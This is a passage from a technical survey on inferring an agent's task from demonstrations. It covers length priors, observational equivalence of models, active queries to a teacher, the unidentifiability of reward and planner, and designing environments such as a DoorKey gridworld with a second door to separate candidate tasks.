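| Likelihood value | 58 trillion to one for the false order | 11 |

Neither prior is strong enough to outweigh ratios of this size. The odds against the extra clause are ten to one under the forest prior and 2.6 to one under the sets-of-chains prior. The false order appeared under the forest prior, which penalises it more.

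If the program used 103 directly as a likelihood value, it would add almost any order that people followed in at least 85% of the demonstrations, under either prior. That would explain the error involving the fork and the spoon. It also fits the result for sets of chains, because a true formula among the top five may still rank below one with a false order. It is unclear from the published description which value the program used, but the treatment of violations is a better explanation for this error than the choice of prior.

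### Odds that never move

More demonstrations or a better search could have changed the answer in these experiments, but Murjani and Patel prove that in some cases no amount of data can change the answer.

Their theorem compares two models of an environment. Each model is an automaton with hidden memory states. When the agent takes action a in memory state q, the model assigns a probability e(q, a)(o) to each possible observation o. The next memory state depends only on q, a and o. The likelihood of a history h under model M is the product of these probabilities:

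L_M(h) = e(q₁, a₁)(o₁) · e(q₂, a₂)(o₂) · … · e(q_T, a_T)(o_T).

The product omits the agent's action probabilities. They would cancel, because the agent follows the same policy π whichever model is correct.

Two models M and M′ are observationally equivalent under π if L_M(h) = L_M′(h) for every history h that π can produce. The theorem states that the posterior odds of two such models equal their prior odds after every history to which the models give nonzero likelihood.

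For the proof, let w and w′ be the prior probabilities of the two models. After history h, the posterior odds are

(w · L_M(h)) / (w′ · L_M′(h)).

The two likelihoods are equal and nonzero, so they cancel and leave odds of w / w′, whatever the length of the history. The likelihoods must be nonzero because 0/0 is undefined, but this condition excludes only histories with zero probability under both models, which nobody can observe.

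Murjani and Patel also proved the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. They point out that an observer of a single run can't distinguish odds that will never move from odds that move slowly.

#### The T-maze

Visiting every state is not enough for the agent, as a small maze shows. The agent has two actions, "wait" and "run", and each observation is either "left" or "right". The cue model stores the first observation and predicts that the agent will see the same side again if it later runs to the end of the corridor. The rival model has no memory and predicts each side with probability 1/2 at every step. The cue model makes the same prediction as the rival whenever the agent waits.

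If the agent always waits, every observed history has the same likelihood under both models, because only running would reveal a difference. In the cue model, the agent still visits both memory states over many episodes, since the first observation leads to the one for "left" or the one for "right", each with probability 1/2.

The cue model has three memory states and the memoryless model has one. If each extra state halves the prior probability, the prior odds are four to one for the memoryless model. Episodes in which the agent only waits don't change these odds, however many there are. Episodes in which the agent waits once and then runs would distinguish the models quickly, because each match between the two observations doubles the odds in favour of the cue model and a single mismatch rules it out.

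In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that tries every action in every state reveals all the transition probabilities. Here the memory state is hidden, and to reveal them the agent must take the right action after the right history. In Murjani and Patel's example, a freight planner avoids a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery on it. The records contain many late deliveries but can't show whether lateness on that lane persists into the next period, because the planner never ships there then.

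#### How to test two models for equivalence

Comparing likelihoods history by history takes time exponential in the length of the histories. It also gives no simple description of where the models differ, because different probabilities can multiply to the same number, as ½ · ⅔ and ⅓ · 1 do. Murjani and Patel look instead for the first step at which the predictions diverge. Their procedure, PEC, runs both automata side by side:

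1. Start with the pair of initial memory states.
2. For each action that the policy can take, compare the two models' probabilities for the next observation. If they differ, stop and report the pair and the action.
3. Otherwise, add every pair of memory states that the agent can reach in one step, and repeat.
4. If no new pairs remain, the models are equivalent under this policy.

PEC needs to visit each pair only once, so its running time grows linearly with the number of pairs and doesn't depend on the length of the histories. In a test, it gave the same answer as a brute-force comparison on all 3,700 pairs of models, and it certified a product with about a million pairs in 4.65 seconds. The simple version requires that the set of actions the agent might take is the same after every history.

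Murjani and Patel applied PEC to the T-maze, two bandit problems and a rotating maze. In all four, the agent's usual policy made the true model equivalent to a rival model. When they simulated data from those policies, the likelihood ratio between the two models was exactly 1 in all ten runs for each environment.

### From models of the world to models of a task

In specification inference, the observer instead knows the environment but not the task, and the task influences the agent's choices. The evidence therefore comes from the action probabilities that cancel in the theorem. The proof still applies, because it requires only that two hypotheses give every possible demonstration the same likelihood. The remaining question is when two tasks meet this condition.

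The prior alone determines how tasks rank against each other if they accept the same traces among those that can occur in the environment, and if the likelihood depends on a task only through which of those traces it accepts.

Roy and Huang call two formulas φ and ψ equivalent relative to an environment E if no trace that can occur in E satisfies exactly one of them. Formulas that are equivalent on all traces are equivalent in every environment, but formulas that are equivalent in one environment may differ on traces that cannot occur there. To test a pair, their program searches jointly over the environment's state and the part of each formula that remains to be satisfied. The search space is finite, so a complete search either finds a possible trace that satisfies only one of the formulas or proves that none exists.

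The maximum-entropy likelihoods meet the second part, because in both versions a formula affects the likelihood only through the set of possible traces that satisfy it. If two formulas are satisfied by the same possible traces, demonstrations therefore can't change their prior odds. For example, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that if the task forbids a kind of tile that the grid doesn't contain, no demonstration on that grid can reveal the prohibition.

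Other likelihoods fail the second part. Clause counting depends on how the observer writes the formula, so it can produce apparent evidence for one of two equivalent tasks. Kasenberg and Scheutz's violation cost can also separate such tasks, because it depends on what remains of a trace after the observer deletes some steps, and the remaining steps may form a trace that can't occur.

Demonstrations can also fail to change the odds between two tasks that are not equivalent. An agent with the task *true* always succeeds, and one with the task *false* always fails. Neither has a reason to prefer any action, so the maximum-entropy model predicts random behaviour for both. In the block-stacking task that Shehab and colleagues studied, the agent likewise acts at random after both success and failure, although it receives a reward of 1 at every step after success and 0 after failure. They therefore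 define reward machines as equivalent when they lead to policies that an outside observer cannot tell apart.

### The locked door

Roy and Huang tested their learner in DoorKey, a gridworld in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk through it to reach the goal. Here k means that the agent is carrying the key, o that the door is open, and g that the agent is at the goal.

In DoorKey, every trace that reaches the goal includes the key and the open door first, so F g and F(k ∧ F g) accept the same possible traces. The same holds for two other formulas:

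| Formula | Nodes | Prior odds in favour of F g, λ = ln 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F g | 2 | – | – |
| F(o ∧ F g) | 5 | 8 to 1 | 8,100 to 1 |
| F(k ∧ F g) | 5 | 8 to 1 | 8,100 to 1 |
| F(k ∧ F(o ∧ F g)) | 8 | 64 to 1 | 66 million to 1 |

Under a maximum-entropy likelihood, these prior odds are also the posterior odds after any number of demonstrations. If an observer reports that F g is 8,100 times as probable as F(k ∧ F g), that ratio reflects only the value of λ. A search for the most restrictive formula would prefer F(k ∧ F g) to F g, but the demonstrations support that choice no better.

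Clause counting errs in the other direction, toward the longer formula. In the template of Shah and colleagues, the task of reaching the goal has one clause, while the task with the key has three: reach the goal, get the key, and get the key first. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds for the longer formula by four, and ten demonstrations multiply them by about a million, even though the traces can't distinguish the two tasks.

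In DoorKey, some formulas that specify an order are equivalent to formulas without one. One of Roy and Huang's targets is ¬o U k, "the door stays closed until the agent has the key". The door can't open before then, so the formula is equivalent to F k, "get the key".

Such equivalences are common. Roy and Huang ran their learner 80 times in four environments, with a teacher that labelled traces. When the learner compared all candidates, it always finished with a formula equivalent to the target in that environment, but only 30 runs returned the target itself. When any sequence of events was possible, 85 of 100 runs returned the target. In their taxi environment, F g and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" agree on every possible trace, because a taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up.

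The locked door also affects what it means to call a task state-based. In DoorKey, the agent needs the key to reach the goal, so if the episode ends there, a reward for reaching the goal expresses both F g and F(k ∧ F g). The length prior therefore determines which formula the observer applies to another environment, not whether the agent's task in this one depends on history. If the door in the other environment is open, an agent with the task F g can ignore the key, but an agent with the task F(k ∧ F g) must fetch it.

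### Four causes of an answer that comes from the prior

Equivalence is one reason the demonstrations may have little influence on which formula is preferred. Three other causes can produce posteriors that look the same.

| Cause | Can a possible trace separate the candidates? | What happens with more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence in the environment | No | The odds stay at the prior odds |
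| A likelihood that ignores the difference | Yes | The odds stay fixed while demonstrations satisfy both formulas |
| Too few demonstrations | Yes | The odds move and can eventually overcome the prior |
| True task outside the class | Yes, but the true task is not a candidate | Its probability stays at zero |

The likelihood can also fail to distinguish formulas that describe different tasks. Without the locked door, the agent can reach the goal with or without the key. The two formulas then differ on possible traces, but with a fixed error rate, demonstrations that include the key are still equally likely under both. To distinguish this cause from equivalence, the observer can search for a possible trace that satisfies only one of the formulas. If one exists and the likelihood ratio is still 1, the likelihood is the cause.

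With too few demonstrations, the prior can outweigh the evidence even when each demonstration is informative. Murjani and Patel compared the true model of the T-maze with a memoryless one, this time with informative data. With two trajectories, the memoryless model ranked higher in 7 of 12 runs. With ten, it did so in only 1 of 48 runs across the four environments. They regard the preference for the memoryless model at two trajectories as correct, because so little data doesn't justify three memory states.

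The evidence can also be so weak that the odds barely seem to change. If random actions satisfy F g only 1% more often than F(k ∧ F g), the crossover formula puts the crossover at 627 demonstrations for λ = ln 8. Candidates this close do occur in practice. In 135 of Roy and Huang's runs in specific environments, a version of the learner that compared only a few candidates stopped at a wrong formula. When these formulas were tested on random traces, the first 60 traces exposed 3 of the errors, and 300 exposed 21. The formulas that passed disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random traces, so an observer who saw only such traces could easily think they were equivalent to it.

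**A true task outside the class.** If a prior gives the true task zero probability, no evidence can raise it. Murjani and Patel illustrate this with all 229 possible memory structures of up to three states for the T-maze. The true statement "history matters" is consistent with 179 of them. A prior restricted to the other 50 excludes the true structure, so the posterior never reaches it. When they mix in a uniform prior over all 229 with a weight of 1%, the true structure has a prior probability of about 1 in 23,000, which is enough to recover it from the data. A length prior with no size limit has the same advantage over a hard cap, because it makes a long formula improbable without ruling it out.

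When every candidate is wrong, more data can make the observer confident in one of them, because the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions are closest to the true distribution, even if none is close. This could happen with the single-chain prior in the scenario where only three of the five points have a required order. Shah and colleagues didn't use that prior there because it excludes the true task. An agent choosing at random among the 20 acceptable orders would produce each one in about 5% of demonstrations. If one order happened to occur nine times and the next most frequent seven times, the data would favour the first by 81 to one under a fixed error rate of 0.1.

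The odds between candidates can't reveal this problem because they only show which candidate fits better. The observer also has to check whether the best candidate fits well. In this example, it would fail on about 95% of the demonstrations, far more than the assumed error rate of 10%.

### When the agent's competence is also unknown

So far, the observer has assumed that the agent tries to complete its task and succeeds more often than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and wants to recover R.

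Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. A planner that maximises a reward behaves like one that minimises that reward's negative. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy π, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs π. The observer therefore can't recover the reward from the policy alone.

A preference for simple explanations might seem to solve this, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that absurd pairs can be almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Their argument measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program:

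1. Any program for a pair that fits also gives a program for the policy, since the observer can run the planner on the reward. The extra code has a fixed length.
2. Given a program for the policy, a little more code produces a planner that ignores its reward and always follows π, together with a reward of zero everywhere.
3. Similar code produces a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward for doing whatever π does. Reversing both gives a planner that takes the worst action, together with a penalty for doing what π does.
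4. All three pairs are therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.

They also argue that the true description of a human's goals and biases is probably more complex than these pairs. An observer who acted on the wrong reward could score very badly on the true one.

The same problem arises with temporal formulas. In the maximum-entropy model, traces that satisfy φ gain a factor of e^β. An agent with the task ¬φ and rationality −β produces the same probabilities, because the traces that violate ¬φ are those that satisfy φ. Any demonstration is therefore as probable under "this agent tries to avoid lava" as under "this agent tries to touch lava and is systematically bad at it". The first task is G ¬red, with three nodes, and the second is F red, with two. If positive and negative rationality are equally probable beforehand, a length prior favours the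 absurd explanation by two to one at λ = ln 2 and by 20 to one at λ = 3.

Habits raise a similar difficulty. A robot that repeats one route could have the task "follow exactly this route", or it could have the task *true* and a planner that always produces this route. The first explanation needs a long formula, and the second needs a complicated planner. If the prior penalises only the formula's length, the observer will always choose *true*.

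A new environment can separate "reach the goal" from "get the key, then reach the goal", but Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this ambiguity remains even if the observer sees the agent's policy in every environment. An agent that tries to touch lava but always does the opposite will avoid it on every grid, just like an agent that tries to avoid lava and succeeds.

One objection is that the true pair could still be the shortest, because the proof shows only that the absurd pairs are longer than the simplest pair by at most a small constant. This could happen if the simplest way to produce the agent's behaviour is to run a real planner on a real goal. A difference of 20 bits would then give the true pair odds of a million to one. But the size of the difference depends on the programming language, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the language to favour the true pair.

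Another objection is that the argument would also apply to physics, so if Occam's razor works there, it might work for preferences too. Physicists explain observations by laws and initial conditions, and they could also move complexity from one to the other, for instance by treating the whole history of the universe as a law. But physicists who only want predictions can use any combination that gives the right ones, while an observer who wants to know the agent's task needs the right division between task and planner. Explanations that predict the same behaviour can divide it in opposite ways.

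The practical solution is to restrict the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call for simple "normative" assumptions of this kind, which the observer can't derive from behaviour alone. Methods for inferring temporal formulas already make one when they require β to be positive or exclude formulas that the agent satisfies less often than chance. Under that assumption, the agent's exact level of competence may matter little. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fixed β at 10 in their experiments on the recharging gridworld and got nearly identical results when they instead chose β to bring the success rate as close as possible to 4/5.

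## Queries and changed environments that settle what the prior had decided

If two tasks make every demonstration equally probable, more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate them. The observer may still be able to ask a teacher whether a particular trace is acceptable, or watch the agent in a different environment. The question helps only if the trace satisfies one task but not the other, and the new environment helps only if the two tasks call for different behaviour there.

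### Performing the most uncertain run

In 2020, Shah and colleagues used two demonstrations, followed by questions, to teach a robot to set a table. For each question, the robot sets the table and the teacher judges whether the result is acceptable. To choose a run, the program adds up the posterior probabilities of all formulas that accept each candidate and picks the one whose total is closest to 50%.

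Suppose the program gives probability 0.7 to "place the bowl and never the fork", and 0.3 to the same task with the extra rule that the plate must come before the bowl. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, and placing the fork violates both, so the teacher's judgement of these runs wouldn't help the program choose between them. The program therefore has the robot place only the bowl, which satisfies just the shorter formula, and asks the teacher to judge the run. Without this question, the robot would always place the plate first, because that satisfies both formulas, even if the teacher doesn't care about the plate.

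In simulations with up to six extra runs, this method gave more accurate beliefs than random runs or further demonstrations. Further demonstrations made the program about as confident as this method did, but in less accurate formulas. Shah and colleagues suggest that several identical demonstrations led it to add requirements that the task didn't have.

Twenty-seven people then taught a real robot, each with two demonstrations and three questions. The robot made no mistakes in the test runs, but its most probable formula was exactly right for only 14 of the 21 people whose task required three objects in a fixed order, and 2 of the 6 whose task made some objects optional.

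### Comparing one guess with every rival

The learner that Roy and Huang published in November 2026 uses no probabilities. It keeps every formula up to a size limit that agrees with all the labels so far, and works as follows:

1. Ask the teacher to label ten random traces.
2. List the smallest formulas that agree with the labels, and take one of them as the current guess.
3. Pick a rival from the list and search for a trace that only one of the two formulas accepts.
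4. If there is such a trace, ask the teacher to label it and delete every formula that disagrees with the label. If this deletes the guess, the rival becomes the new guess.
5. If there is no such trace, the two formulas are equivalent, so delete the rival without asking.
6. When no rivals are left, add the formulas of the next size and repeat until the limit.

The search in step 3 tracks what each formula still requires after each step of a trace. For example, if neither a nor b holds at the first step, a U b has already failed, but F b can still be satisfied. If b holds at the second step, F b is satisfied, so this two-step trace separates the formulas. The program tries shorter traces first.

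In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. The current guess is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires a delivery at some point after each pickup. The alternative is the true task, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). The program finds the trace pickup, pickup, deliver, which satisfies only the guess. The teacher rejects the trace, so the program switches to the alternative.

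Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, five times each, with a simulated teacher that always labeled correctly. Any sequence of events was possible for 20 of the targets, and the other 16 belonged to the Office, Taxi and DoorKey environments. When the learner compared all rivals, it always found the target or an equivalent formula. The table shows the average number of labels it needed, including the initial traces.

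| Size of target | Any trace possible | In an environment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| 7 | 20.9 | – |

For targets of size 7, the program generated 3.9 million formulas on average. Halving that number until one formula is left would take 22 labels. The learner could manage with slightly fewer because many of the formulas are equivalent.

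Overall, runs average 16.2 labels when any trace is possible and 12.5 in environments. Roy and Huang subtract the ten initial traces and report 6.2 and 2.5 additional queries. The 2.5 is probably too low, because some runs in environments used only five labels in total, so the program apparently counts repeated initial traces once.

### Stopping after three rivals

Roy and Huang also tested a version that compares the guess with only three rivals per round and stops if it can't separate any of them from the guess. Its success depends on which rivals come first:

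| Order of rivals | Successes, any trace possible (of 100) | Successes in environments (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 92 | 40 |
| Most similar behaviour first | 64 | 40 |
| Least similar behaviour first | 100 | 41 |
| Most even split of the candidates first | 100 | 64 |

The program measures similarity by how often two formulas agree on 200 random traces. The most similar rivals are often other ways of writing the current guess, so the program finds no disagreement and stops too early. This problem is worse in an environment, where more formulas are equivalent. In the Office world, only 5 of 35 runs succeeded when the program tried the smallest rivals first.

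An observer who checks a few short alternatives by hand could make the same mistake. Even if no possible trace distinguishes the current formula from the short alternatives, one may still distinguish it from a longer alternative.

### Hints in words

The learner can also ask the teacher general questions, such as whether any events happen in the wrong order. A "yes" points to formulas that depend on order, such as a U b and F(a ∧ F b). The learner can use the answer to rank the candidate formulas, or to search formulas of the suggested kind first.

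Restricting the search with correct hints reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 when any trace was possible, and from 12.5 to 10.5 in environments. The teacher can also state a specific requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". For targets where the simulated teacher had such a hint, the average fell from 16.0 to 14.1 when any trace was possible, and from 13.7 to 11.9 in environments.

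Incorrect hints did no harm when the program used them only for ranking, and it still succeeded in every run if it compared all rivals. When it used them to restrict the search, it succeeded in only 74 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces and 43 of 80 in environments. With incorrect specific requirements, it succeeded in 58 of 100. The program widens its search only if no formula of the suggested kind fits the labels, but a wrong formula of that kind often fits them.

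Runs with incorrect restrictive hints used an average of only 8.8 labels in the environments tested, so the number of labels doesn't make the failures obvious. A restrictive hint can act like a prior of zero, which no evidence can overturn, whereas a ranking hint resembles a prior that evidence can overturn.

### Where size order still matters

The learner starts from a shortest formula and considers longer ones only after it has compared the shorter ones. If it compares all competing formulas, the order within each size class makes little difference. The four orders in the table above changed the average number of labels by at most 3%.

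In an environment, however, considering shorter formulas first can determine which formula the learner returns. No trace possible in DoorKey separates F g from F(k ∧ F g). The learner reaches F g among the formulas with two nodes, and no other formula with two nodes or fewer accepts the same possible traces. When F(k ∧ F g) comes up later, the learner deletes it without asking the teacher. It therefore returns F g whichever of the two tasks the teacher has in mind.

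The size limit is also a strong assumption. Roy and Huang set it to one more than the target's size in every run, and allowed a temporal depth of three only for the two targets that needed it. A user who doesn't know the formula can't choose limits this way. If the size limit is too low, the true task may not be among the candidates. A generous limit takes a lot of memory. Raising it from eight to nine for one target produced 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB.

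### Experiments that take several steps

Murjani and Patel distinguish models of an environment by choosing the agent's actions. Their equivalence test, PEC, identifies the memory states and action for which two models differ. The remaining problem is to find a sequence of actions that reaches such a state.

They score a sequence α by its expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about which model is true:

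EIG(α) = H(before) − Σ P(h) · H(after h).

H is the entropy of the model probabilities, and the sum runs over every history h that α can produce. In the T-maze, suppose the cue model and the memoryless model are equally probable, and the agent waits once and then runs. Both models predict "left" or "right" with equal probability at the first step, so that step gives no information. At the second step, the side matches the first one with probability 3/4. A match raises the probability of the cue model to 2/3, and a mismatch rules it out. The entropy therefore falls from 0.69 nats to an average of 0.48.

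Every first action has an expected gain of exactly zero in all four test environments, so a planner that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer one over another. In one bandit problem, pulling arm 1 and then arm 2 unlocks the highest reward, but neither pull is informative by itself, and the one-step planner never found the sequence. In the rotating maze, whether it found the right experiment depended only on the order in which the program listed the actions. A planner that compared complete sequences found an informative one in every environment, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length.

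Murjani and Patel then varied the length of the corridor. In a corridor of depth d, the agent must take d − 1 steps to reach the last room and then test it. A planner therefore needs to look d steps ahead to find this experiment, and PEC can compute d before planning starts. The table gives the average base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true model.

| Depth | Random actions, 5 runs | Designed experiment, 5 runs | Random actions, 25 runs | Designed experiment, 25 runs |
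|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 3.01 | 8.49 | 15.05 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.01 | 3.43 | 15.05 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 3.01 | 1.51 | 15.05 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 3.01 | 0.39 | 15.05 |

Each designed run multiplies the odds by four, regardless of depth. At depth eight, 25 runs with random actions give odds of about 2.5 to one, less than a single designed run gives.

Better exploration narrows the gap between random and designed experiments. At depth eight, random actions produce a distinguishing history with probability 0.4%. A standard heuristic that first goes to a known memory state and then acts at random raises this to 12%. In the four original environments, where two to four steps are enough to produce such a history, designed experiments did no better than random ones.

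### Asking how the agent would act after a given history

The reward-machine method that Shehab and colleagues published in April 2026 compares how the agent acts in the same grid cell after different histories. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so an active version of the method chooses which ones to examine:

1. Find machines that fit the policy for short histories, and sample some of them.
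2. Look for pairs of longer histories that end in the same cell.
3. Prefer pairs for which about half of the sampled machines predict the same memory state and the other half predict different ones.
4. Check the agent's policy after the 250 best pairs. Whenever its action probabilities differ, rule out the machines that predicted the same memory state.
5. Increase the length by one and repeat.

A pair of histories rules out candidate machines only if the agent acts differently after each. If it acts the same way after both, the pair rules out none of them, because an agent can act the same way in two different memory states.

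In the warehouse task, more than 150,000 machines fitted the policy for histories of up to three steps. With 100 sampled machines, the active method narrowed the candidates to the true machine and renamed copies of it by history length 12 in all 15 trials. Randomly chosen pairs produced no useful constraints even at length 20. In the task of patrolling four rooms, the active method started with 1,152 candidates, sampled 200 of them, and found the true machine by length 13 in 29 of 30 trials. Random pairs left an average of 378 candidates at that length. The active method also took half as long as examining every history up to length nine, and needed 0.15 GB instead of 25 GB to store the constraints.

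This method doesn't need a teacher to label traces, but it does need the agent's exact action probabilities after any history it selects.

### Adding a second door

In DoorKey, an observer can distinguish "reach the goal" from "get the key, then reach the goal" by adding a second door and leaving it open, so that the agent can reach the goal without the key. Moving the key isn't enough, because the agent must still fetch it wherever it is.

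A teacher can now decide between F g and F(k ∧ F g) with one label. Roy and Huang's search would find a trace in which the agent goes through the open door without the key. If the teacher accepts the trace, F(k ∧ F g) is wrong, and if the teacher rejects it, F g is wrong. A reliable label outweighs the prior odds of 8,100 to one at λ = 3, or any other finite odds.

If no teacher is available, the observer can watch the agent in the new environment. The table uses the maximum-entropy likelihood, sets λ = 3, and gives both tasks the same success rate. The random-satisfaction rates are invented. The table covers the case where the agent fetches the key in every demonstration.

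| Environment | Random rate of F g | Random rate of F(k ∧ F g) | Evidence for the key task per demonstration | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a locked door | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 to 1 | no number suffices |
| Open door, key beside the route | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.33 to 1 | 32 |
| Open door, key in a side room | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 to 1 | 4 |
| Open door, key at the far end of the building | 0.2 | 0.002 | 100 to 1 | 2 |

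Once the second door is open, moving the key away from the route makes each demonstration more informative, because an agent is less likely to fetch a distant key by accident. If the key is in the side room and the agent ignores it, that single run favours F g by 44 to one, assuming a success rate of 0.9.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define when an environment can separate an intended goal from a proxy goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. An environment is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. Moving the cheese elsewhere separates "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner".

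The definition is asymmetric. If the intended task is to get the key and then reach the goal, F(k ∧ F g), and the proxy is just to reach the goal, F g, then every policy that succeeds at the proxy also succeeds at the intended task when the only door is locked, but some don't when there is also an open door. If the roles are reversed and only success counts, the open door makes no difference, because an agent that fetches the key and then reaches the goal still succeeds at F g. A run without the key is therefore strong evidence against F(k ∧ F g), while a run with the key counts against F g only because the detour was unnecessary.

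In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tried to collect as many keys as possible and only sometimes visited chests. An observer who had seen only the training mazes could easily have inferred that the agent's task was to open chests.

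### Choosing which environment to try

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an observer who can watch an agent in several environments. Some ambiguity remains in all of them. For example, multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the agent's behaviour. Similarly, F g and F F g accept the same traces in every environment. If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, a small (logarithmic) number of environments removes the rest of the ambiguity. If the observer must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal. These results cover rewards on states, so they don't directly apply to tasks that depend on the order of events.

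In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the environment in which the observer's current beliefs would lead to the worst results. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected loss relative to an agent that knows the true reward, then choose the environment where that loss is highest. In their example, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze reveal only the nearest goal, while three well-chosen mazes reveal all three goals and most of the lava.

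This criterion might not lead an observer to add the second door. A policy that always fetches the key satisfies both candidate tasks, so an agent that doesn't know which is correct loses only the time the detour takes.

A strong length prior can also make the right experiment look pointless. At odds of 8,100 to one for F g, an experiment's expected information gain is at most 0.0012 nats, compared with 0.69 at even odds. Shah and colleagues' rule would also rarely select a run without the key, because the program would already assign it a 99.99% probability of being acceptable. Roy and Huang's learner avoids this problem because it compares every formula up to the size limit, however improbable a length prior would make it.

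### When the observer can't ask or change anything

Labels help only if the teacher knows the task and judges correctly. Shah and colleagues assume a teacher who makes no mistakes, and so do Roy and Huang. In Roy and Huang's method, a single wrong label permanently removes the true formula. They leave noisy labels and tests with human users to future work. A teacher who has only seen locked doors may also never have considered whether the key matters when a door is open.

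Using a changed environment to infer the task requires an observer who can control the environment and an agent that still has the same task there. Even then, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the observer must assume something about how well the agent pursues its task.

An observer who has only recordings of past behaviour can't use any of these methods to gather new evidence, but searching for a distinguishing trace or PEC can still show which observation is missing. In Murjani and Patel's freight example, the missing observation is a single shipment sent on the lane just after a late delivery.
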